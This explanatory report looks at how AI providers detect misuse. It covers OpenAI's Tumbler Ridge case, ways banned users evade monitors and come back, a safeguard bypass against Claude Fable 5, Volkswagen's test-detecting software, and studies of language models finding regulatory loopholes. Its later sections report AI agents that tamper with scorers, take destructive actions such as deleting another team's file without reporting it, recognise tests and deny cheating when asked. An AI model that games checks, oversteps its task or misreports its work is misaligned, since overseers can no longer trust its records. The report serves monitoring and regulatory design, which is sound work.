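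### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

Appeals correct only decisions that were too harsh, since nobody appeals a response that was too weak. The best-known example of a weak response is OpenAI's handling of one account in 2025.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the account did not meet its standard for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

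On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, and five students and a teacher at the local school. About 25 people were injured. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed.

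The monitor and the first stage of human review had both worked. The dispute is about OpenAI's choice to ban the account rather than report it to police. Two weeks after the shooting, an OpenAI vice-president, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that the company had loosened its criteria for reporting several months earlier. An account can now meet them even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under these criteria. Global News said in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it had asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

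Less is certain about why OpenAI made the original decision. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. According to Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the newer complaints allege that OpenAI's safety team found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but the public relations team overruled it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any role and said that the investigators report to him. The Wall Street Journal's account supports the claim that some employees wanted to call the police, but it does not establish who overruled them or why. A provider can avoid part of this dispute by recording, at the time, who decided not to report a case and why.

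British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI. It asserts that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy", Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI* on September 21. That may be true, but the police already knew the shooter. They had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have led to a stronger response, or only to another visit.

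This uncertainty can be added to the threshold. Let s be the chance that a report would prevent the harm. Reporting is then the better choice when

q ≥ A / (A + s × M)

where q is the probability that the user is planning an attack. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit. If a report always prevented the attack, OpenAI should report at a probability of about 0.1%. If it worked one time in ten, the threshold would be about 1%. Putting such numbers on lives is crude, and a factor of 1,000 is probably too low for a school shooting. A higher factor would lower the threshold further. Either way, the calculation supports reporting well before an attack looks likely, and a standard of "credible and imminent" risk could easily be stricter than that.

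Needless reports still do harm, and the harm grows with the number of users. At a threshold of 1%, up to 99 of every 100 people who only just meet it would have planned nothing. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police contact can cause. People who write violent fiction, or who confide frightening thoughts to a chatbot because they want help, would be among those reported. One shooting is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen. An estimate would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had flagged and what happened to their owners, which the company has not published.

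A provider also has options between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults, who can name a trusted contact. Neither feature helps with a user who has not set it up. A ban alone takes one tool away from a dangerous person but does not alert anyone else to the danger, and if the user comes back under another name, the provider loses track of them too.

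Canada's privacy law did not require OpenAI to tell the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum standard for reporting and argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". A legal standard would take the reporting decision away from people with a stake in the company's reputation. It could also push companies to protect themselves by reporting almost anything violent, so lawmakers would need to consider how many reports the police can investigate.

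## Users who try to avoid detection

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter but missed a second account, and every provider that enforces rules faces some version of this problem. Once people know a monitor exists, some who want to break the rules change the behavior it measures and pursue the same aim another way.

Users who try to avoid detection may split a forbidden task into requests that look harmless, as the simulated attackers in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark do, or spread it over several accounts. They may invent an innocent purpose, or move to a model that nobody monitors. They also learn a little from each refusal about what is blocked. If flags fall after a provider announces a new check, the cause could therefore be fewer violations or more successful evasion.

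### When evasion pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant starts with an input x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y), so the best choice is the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

"Strategic Classification" opens with a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that no one reads. The paper models this as a game between Jury, which chooses a classifier, and Contestant, which can change the input being classified. Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it changes the input only if reaching an acceptable one costs less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that its verdict on the changed input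 is correct for the original input.

A monitor accepts a request by not flagging it. Suppose it checks 10,000 permitted requests and 100 violations, and each violation scores 0.90 if the user words it plainly. Violators can lower the score in steps of 0.01, and each step costs them $2 in time and in help they lose by asking less directly. For 80 of the violators, an unflagged answer is worth $50, and for the other 20 it is worth $200. Honest users don't adapt, because most have never thought about the monitor.

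| Threshold | Cost per step | Violations flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, before violators adapt | – | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.80 | $2 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.65 | $2 | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| 0.80 | $5 | 80 | 100 | 44% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a violator needs 11 steps to lower the score to 0.79. That costs $22, so all 100 violators do it. At a threshold of 0.65, they need 26 steps, which cost $52, so evasion isn't worthwhile for the 80 who value an answer at $50. But the stricter threshold also flags 400 more honest requests. Some of the users who sent them could add an explanation if they knew it would help. However, a security engineer can't make security work look like something else, and a user who writes poor English may find every step more expensive.

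The last row shows a better option, where available. If each step costs $5, the original threshold stops the same 80 violators without flagging any more honest users. A provider should therefore prefer signals that violators lose a lot by changing. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where removing the malware link would defeat the purpose of the spammer's message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only slightly.

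A provider may be unable to compute the best classifier efficiently. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change depends on one value for the starting point and another for the end point. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve. In the game, both players know the costs, but a real provider has to guess them.

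### How banned users came back

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on real attempts to avoid detection. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned "within days". Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards.

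Larger organisations keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. After Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A lone producer of fake news in Bangladesh did much the same on a smaller scale, rotating through 29 accounts.

Some attackers use other people's accounts. One hacktivist worked for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Banning an account in such a case affects the victim before it affects the attacker.

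Bans and refusals also push people to other models. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu did the work on Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked it on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, so the classifiers reduced the harm without stopping the project. A user who moves to an equally capable model elsewhere loses much less.

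Evaders can learn systematically from refusals. An AI lab that Anthropic does not name sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different approach to extract its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked. Automation makes this trial and error easier. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A similar loop could reword requests to an AI provider.

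### What gave them away

Many of these users gave themselves away during the routine work of running an operation. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes others who had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how they kept their operation secret.

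Language is another clue that is hard to remove. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts in Russia promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. The operators hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove signs of Russian from its English posts, Bitdefender reported, but they wrote the instructions in Russian. In OpenAI's February cases, users claiming to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland office hours. Changing either habit would have made their work harder.

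Repeated routines and shared proxies also linked accounts. The Bangladeshi operation requested its stories in identical batches, and Anthropic built detections for that pattern because it expected the operator to return. In another case, logins came through the same proxies used by a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

None of these signals is enough on its own, because many honest people use a VPN or write in Chinese. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. Investigators need several independent signals, including at least one about the conduct that the policy forbids.

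### Evaders who stay hidden

Threat reports can describe only operators who were caught, so they can't show how common evasion is. The mistakes they describe may be typical only of careless operators, because a group that never mentioned its employer, never reused a proxy and wrote in faultless English would not appear in the reports.

Even the known cases have not all been published. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, which it describes as a subset of the company's bans. The September cases are those the company found most notable and new.

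Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came to light through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. This is some direct evidence that internal monitoring misses operations, but nine selected cases are too few to estimate how many.

Only one case in the September report involved Fable or the more capable Mythos models, and it concerned copying the model's abilities. Strong safeguards may explain the low count, but Fable 5 was also publicly available for only about two months of the period, at least one group abandoned it for easier targets, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

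Providers seldom learn what happens after a refusal. OpenAI refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user had written that report elsewhere, the refusal would have appeared to stop the campaign.

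Bans have similar limits. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that returned after the company had exposed it a year earlier. By then the operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools. In another case, OpenAI noted that part of a network stayed active on X after the company banned its ChatGPT accounts.

### The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline

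Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because of US export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using it, including the company's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

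Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, because every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and several could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said the Amazon technique had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its broad classifiers also block. This margin is like the stricter threshold in the example, where an evader must give up more of what made the request useful. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its test with weaker models is reasonable and others could repeat it.

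Before the model returned, engineers trained a classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is the classifier's recall on one known technique. It is good evidence that the technique is now mostly blocked, but it does not measure recall on misuse in general or on techniques nobody has reported.

Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it tested or how much they varied. Even a 1% miss rate matters if someone can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give them a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of blocked requests should draw attention to the account. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

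The figure also leaves out false positives, so a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more.

Recall on a technique also doesn't measure how much harm the technique could do. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. The most serious kind is a universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30, though Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses.

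### Five defences and their costs

| Defence | Evasion it makes harder | Cost to privacy | Cost in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory across sessions | Splitting a job into small parts | The provider stores conversations for longer | Unrelated pieces of honest work can look like a plan |
| Identity checks, with wider access for vetted users | Opening new accounts | Users hand over proof of who they are | Honest users who cannot qualify still face strict checks |
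| Delayed account action | Learning what led to a ban | Investigators watch suspects for longer | Innocent accounts may be swept up with a network |
| Shared intelligence | Moving to another provider | Details about users reach other companies | One company's mistake can spread |
| Varied checks | Learning from refusals | More material may go to reviewers | Similar harmless requests get different results |

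Memory across sessions would have helped against an Iranian malware developer described by Anthropic. Claude refused nine in ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the job into smaller sessions. Such memory requires stored records, however, and the platform for life scientists had used a service that stores no data. Closing such services to everyone would also affect customers who chose them to protect medical or legal records.

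Identity checks make it harder to get a replacement account. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. A provider can also loosen its checks for people it has vetted. Mythos 5 shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners can use it for defensive security. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 also returned in June, before Fable 5, to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In the numerical example, if vetted users sent 300 of the 400 extra requests that the stricter threshold flagged, keeping the old threshold for them would reduce the number of permitted requests flagged from 500 to 200.

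Anthropic found scientists redesigning toxins for stated medical purposes. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such work, and that advanced biological capabilities are therefore safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. This is a strong argument against relying on classifiers alone, but the people in these cases were working scientists, and checking their identities would not have settled what the research was for. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

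An evader who is banned immediately can work out roughly what went wrong and still has any reserve accounts. If the provider waits, it can map the network of accounts and close them all at once. For this reason, Anthropic prefers to attribute fraudulent accounts to an organisation before acting. But the abuse can continue on a large scale during the delay. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so another week at that rate would have added about 20 million. Delay suits slow abuse such as spam or data collection, provided the monitor still blocks individual dangerous requests.

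OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about people returning to its platform after a ban led to the discovery of an operation producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Companies can limit the loss of privacy by exchanging network addresses and account details instead of conversations. But many unrelated people may share one VPN address, and a user who wins an appeal at one company may remain under suspicion at another unless the first company passes on the correction.

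Keeping a check secret is a weak defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and that outsiders can work out the rest from the check's verdicts. Varying the check makes each verdict less informative. Suppose the provider in the example applies the 0.65 threshold to a random fifth of requests and 0.80 to the rest. It then flags about 180 permitted requests instead of 500. A violator who has lowered a request's score to 0.79 still has a one in five chance of being flagged, which rises to 89% over ten requests. Each request is still worth making, with an expected gain of 0.8 × $50 − $22, or $18, unless a flag leads someone to examine the whole account. An honest user whose requests score 0.70 has the same 89% chance of being flagged over ten requests, so the first flag should lead to a review, not a suspension.

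## Companies and AI agents that satisfy the check instead of the rule

Gaming means satisfying the measure of compliance without doing what the rule is for. A company that needs a passing grade from a monitor has a motive to find out what the monitor measures and improve that instead of its product. Such a company wants its product to be examined and approved, whereas users who break the rules want the monitor to overlook them.

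A hypothetical company sells software for ranking job applicants, a high-risk system under the AI Act, and a compliance tool grades its documentation and test results. The company could submit only favourable results. If a biased product has a 30% chance of passing a bias test by luck, testing it on five separate samples of applicants gives an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of at least one pass. The company could also build the product to recognise the tool's standard set of CVs and rank those fairly. If a rule requires human oversight, it could pay someone to approve 900 rankings an hour, which meets the letter of the rule. Or it could keep rewriting the documentation or retraining the product until the tool awards a pass.

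Tuning a product to the tool is easy to automate, because the tool returns a grade after every attempt. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a dangerous case in which a law restricts the export of models able to help people make pathogens, and an automated tool determines which models the law covers. Someone who wanted such a model could use the tool's verdicts as a training signal to build one. Limiting access to the tool would reduce this risk, but their proposal also requires every regulated company to have access to it.

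### Volkswagen's test mode

The best-documented case of a product that behaved well only when tested comes from the car industry. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits and still build a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the test.

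US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The tests followed published drive cycles, or fixed sequences of speeds, which the software detected. During a test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road, the software cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

By about 2012, some of the cars had hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly needs to turn when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold and described it as an improvement to durability and emissions.

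In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road emissions measurements from a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but the measurements did not explain why. Regulators tested the cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical faults for more than 18 months. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports of 11 million worldwide.

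The cars had passed the official tests since the 2009 model year. A more precise laboratory test would have made no difference, because the existing tests already measured the cars' laboratory performance accurately. The road tests worked, even though the researchers had no need for access to the code, because they measured the same cars under conditions the software did not treat as a test.

An AI compliance test with a fixed, published set of questions has the same weakness as an emissions test with a published drive cycle, because a product can be designed to recognise the test. Some recent AI models show signs of recognising tests without being programmed to.

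### Loopholes in real regulations

A company can also follow every written rule and still defeat the rules' purpose, and AI could make such strategies much easier to find. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds.

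The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that score well. In each round, the model read a regulation, the scoring rules and a list of loopholes already closed, and wrote plans in ordinary language. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, simulated the results and scored them. Plans that used a closed loophole received no reward. Whenever a new loophole worked, the software added a patch, a rule that closed it, before the next round.

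On the real regulations, the model found 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of those loopholes. In a simulation that rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply, the model's plan exploited weaknesses that nine of the ten real amendments address, for instance by booking a flight to a farther city and getting off at the stopover. In a simulation of US drug patents, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003. It then found payments between drug companies that a 2013 Supreme Court ruling opened to antitrust challenge, and later practices that Congress has only proposed to restrict.

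Training added less than these results suggest. The same model without the training found 54% of the historical loopholes when the researchers collected as many plans from it as from the trained model. In the invented worlds, this method found 61% of the loopholes, compared with 52% for training. A company may therefore not need special training to get such plans from an ordinary model. The model had probably also read about some of the real loopholes before the experiment, although its results in the invented worlds suggest that memory does not fully explain its success.

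The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to get a high score. When asked to criticise its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. In five 100-round simulations, it kept finding loopholes despite the patches, and in some later strategies it used the patches' wording but kept the same trick. Liu and colleagues stress that the simulations demonstrate a mechanism and do not measure real damage. They also did not test human review or monitoring after deployment, which could work better.

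### When an AI agent writes the evidence

If AI agents take over compliance work, a company may submit false evidence without anyone there intending to. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are six of the 20 models:

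| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report. The confidence intervals for the cheating rates are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

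If the applicant-ranking company has an agent run and record 40 tests, and the agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each, there is a 27% chance that the file contains at least one false record. At a cheating rate of 4.1%, that chance is 81%, and at 62.8%, about 25 of the 40 records would be false. The real rates for compliance work could be higher or lower than Gray Swan's. They are likely to be higher when the product fails a test and the agent has been told to deliver a pass.

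The company can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

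Forbidding AI agents to cheat reduces cheating, but some still cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more in response to anti-cheating prompts. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so a monitor that watched only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

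Agents that share their work can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of those agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A company that catches a false record should therefore reject it and also remove it from any shared folder that other agents read.

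It is safer to have separate software run the tests and store the raw results where the agent can't change them, so that the agent only writes up the results. A reviewer can also repeat some tests. Repeating five of the 40 would almost certainly expose an agent that had faked 25, but if the agent had faked only one, the chance of finding it would be just 12.5%.

### Reporting everything to avoid blame

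The operator of a monitor can also game the system. If the law punishes missed violations but not needless reports, the operator's safest policy is to report everything. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2011) analyses this problem in banks' reports of possible money laundering.

In the model, a bank monitors a transfer, gets a high or low signal of suspicion, and decides whether to file a report. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one. The government decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes a transfer the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

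In simplified form, let β be the probability that the transfer is laundering, given the bank's signal. Let d be the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting when

β × d × F > c

Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The probability of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. If a report costs $100 and d is 10%, the bank reports high-signal transfers once the fine exceeds $12,000, and low-signal transfers too once it exceeds about $892,000. At that point a reported transfer has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same as a transfer picked at random, so the reports no longer help identify laundering.

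An earlier version of the paper, Takáts (2006), compares the model with US experience. Fines rose after the Patriot Act of 2001 (AmSouth Bank was fined $50 million), and banks filed more reports. But prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Regulators also identified "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions mainly to protect themselves. This pattern fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

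Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also needs some fine, since a bank that faced none would not monitor or report. Inspectors can also examine how a bank makes its decisions, while a fine for a missed case depends on that case's outcome.

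Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a needless report costs the bank money. The model also implies, counterintuitively, that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering. The government investigates these kinds harder, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank.

AI providers face a similar imbalance. OpenAI faces lawsuits over one account it didn't report to the police, while a person it reports needlessly may never find out why an officer visited. A provider can attach the conversation to its report, which gives the police much more information than the model's yes-or-no answer if they have time to read it.

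### Raising the threshold to improve the figures

An operator that wants good published figures has the opposite temptation. Say a provider publishes its precision, as judged by its own reviewers:

| Threshold | Flags | Upheld | Published figure | Violations missed, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 200 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 510 |

The provider more than doubles the published figure by raising the threshold, but it misses 310 more violations. It would probably also get fewer appeals. The change may be sensible if each flag leads to an automatic suspension, so the table alone doesn't prove gaming. But nobody outside the company could judge the change from the published figure, because that figure leaves out the threshold and the missed violations.

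### Which remedies work

Unannounced checks work against a product that detects tests only if they resemble ordinary use. An unannounced run of the usual drive cycle would not have caught Volkswagen, because the software responded to the cycle itself. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An auditor of the applicant-ranking software could submit realistic applications through an ordinary customer's account. If the product treated 5% of applicants unfairly, 59 applications would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was treated unfairly. To recognise the unfair treatment, the auditor would need pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name.

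Measuring outcomes is harder to game than checking documents. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test cars in use with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. Liu and colleagues also favour monitoring outcomes, especially for plans made up of permitted steps. For the applicant-ranking software, the outcome might be which applicants employers interview over a year. But that information arrives late and also depends on the employers' own choices.

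Using several measures helps if no single trick satisfies all of them. Three tools that grade the same document are little better than one. By contrast, testing cars both in the laboratory and on the road exposed Volkswagen's trick, which lowered emissions only in the laboratory. The same principle applies to the figures an operator publishes. If the provider in the table also had to publish an estimate of missed violations, raising the threshold would worsen that estimate while improving the figure it already publishes.

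Heavier penalties are less reliable. In SocioHack, multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the discovery of loopholes but hardly reduced the share found, probably because many plans avoided the conduct that triggered a penalty. In Takáts's model, large fines for misses can make reports useless. Penalties for giving a compliance tool false information avoid both problems, because they target deception instead of honest errors of judgment.

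### How a regulator could prove manipulation

O’Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved compliance tool properly could get fewer inspections, or a presumption in court that they had complied. They would deny this protection to a company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it, but someone would have to prove that the company had done so.

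Emissions law is a useful precedent because it defines a defeat device largely by its effect. ICCT's *Defeat Devices Under the U.S. and EU Passenger Vehicle Emissions Testing Regulations* (2016) quotes a definition that covers devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. An AI law could presume manipulation when a product does much worse in ordinary use than under the tool's test, and leave the company to explain the difference. If a product broke the rule in 10 of 1,000 test cases and 60 of 1,000 ordinary ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

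The company might answer that ordinary cases are harder, much as Volkswagen blamed technical faults. The regulator could run identical cases in the tool's usual format and through a customer account with every sign of a test removed. The regulator would have to repeat each case many times, because AI products can give different answers to the same input. If a clear difference remained, the product would almost certainly be responding to the test itself.

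This would prove that the product behaved differently, but not that anyone at the company knew. Proving that takes internal records, which a guilty company has a motive to destroy. Volkswagen's guilty plea covered obstruction of justice as well as the fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. A law could therefore protect only companies that keep every version of what they submitted to the tool, the grade each version received and a log of changes to the product. Forty submissions with new wording and no change to the product would suggest tuning, but they could also come from a company correcting a badly written document, so the regulator would still need to check whether the final text was true. The law could also require companies to register their tests before running them, which would make it obvious if they left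 out results.

If an AI agent fakes a test record without the company's knowledge, the company has not knowingly manipulated the tool. But it has submitted misleading information, and O'Keefe and Frazier's wording does not require knowledge for that. Withdrawing the protection would be harsh on a company that had taken reasonable care, but protecting every company that did not know would reward those that never checked their agents' work.

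## Measuring what a monitor gets wrong

To publish an estimate of the violations its monitor missed, a provider has to look for them in sessions the monitor did not flag. The provider in the earlier example has 10 million sessions a day, and its classifier flags about 10,090 of them and catches 90 violations. By reading the flagged sessions, staff can calculate the classifier's precision, which is about 0.9%, but not its recall, which is 90 divided by all violations, including the unflagged ones. Recall would be 90% if the classifier missed 10 violations and 9% if it missed 910, but the flagged sessions would be the same in both cases.

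### Random samples of unflagged sessions

The most direct way to estimate missed violations is to have people review a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose staff review 10,000 and find no violations. If a share p of all unflagged sessions are violations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound is about 3 violations per 10,000 unflagged sessions. At 10 million sessions a day, that allows about 3,000 missed violations a day. With 90 violations correctly flagged a day, the classifier's recall could be anywhere from about 3% (90 / 3,090) to 100%.

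The upper bound falls slowly as staff read more sessions. Reading the 10,000 sessions at two minutes each already takes more than 330 hours. To bring the upper bound down to 10 misses a day, staff would have to read about 3 million sessions without finding a violation, and if there were 10 misses a day, they would expect to find three. Random sampling is much more useful for common violations. If 1 in 200 unflagged sessions broke the rule, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 misses, enough to estimate the total to within about 28%.

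A provider can draw a random sample without guessing what missed violations look like. A new form of evasion appears in the sample about as often as it does in the traffic. But the reviewer still has to recognise it, and someone who reads a single session will not recognise a job that a user has split across five sessions. A provider has to sample whole accounts to find those violations.

### Samples weighted towards suspicious cases

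Staff can find more misses per hour by reading a larger share of the sessions that look suspicious, but any estimate of total misses then has to correct for this. Suppose a risk score picks out the 100,000 most suspicious unflagged sessions, leaving about 9.9 million others. Staff read 5,000 from each group and find 50 violations in the suspicious group and none in the other. Each session they read in the suspicious group represents 20 sessions in that group, so the estimate is 1,000 misses. Without the correction, 50 violations in 10,000 sessions would suggest 50,000 misses across all 10 million.

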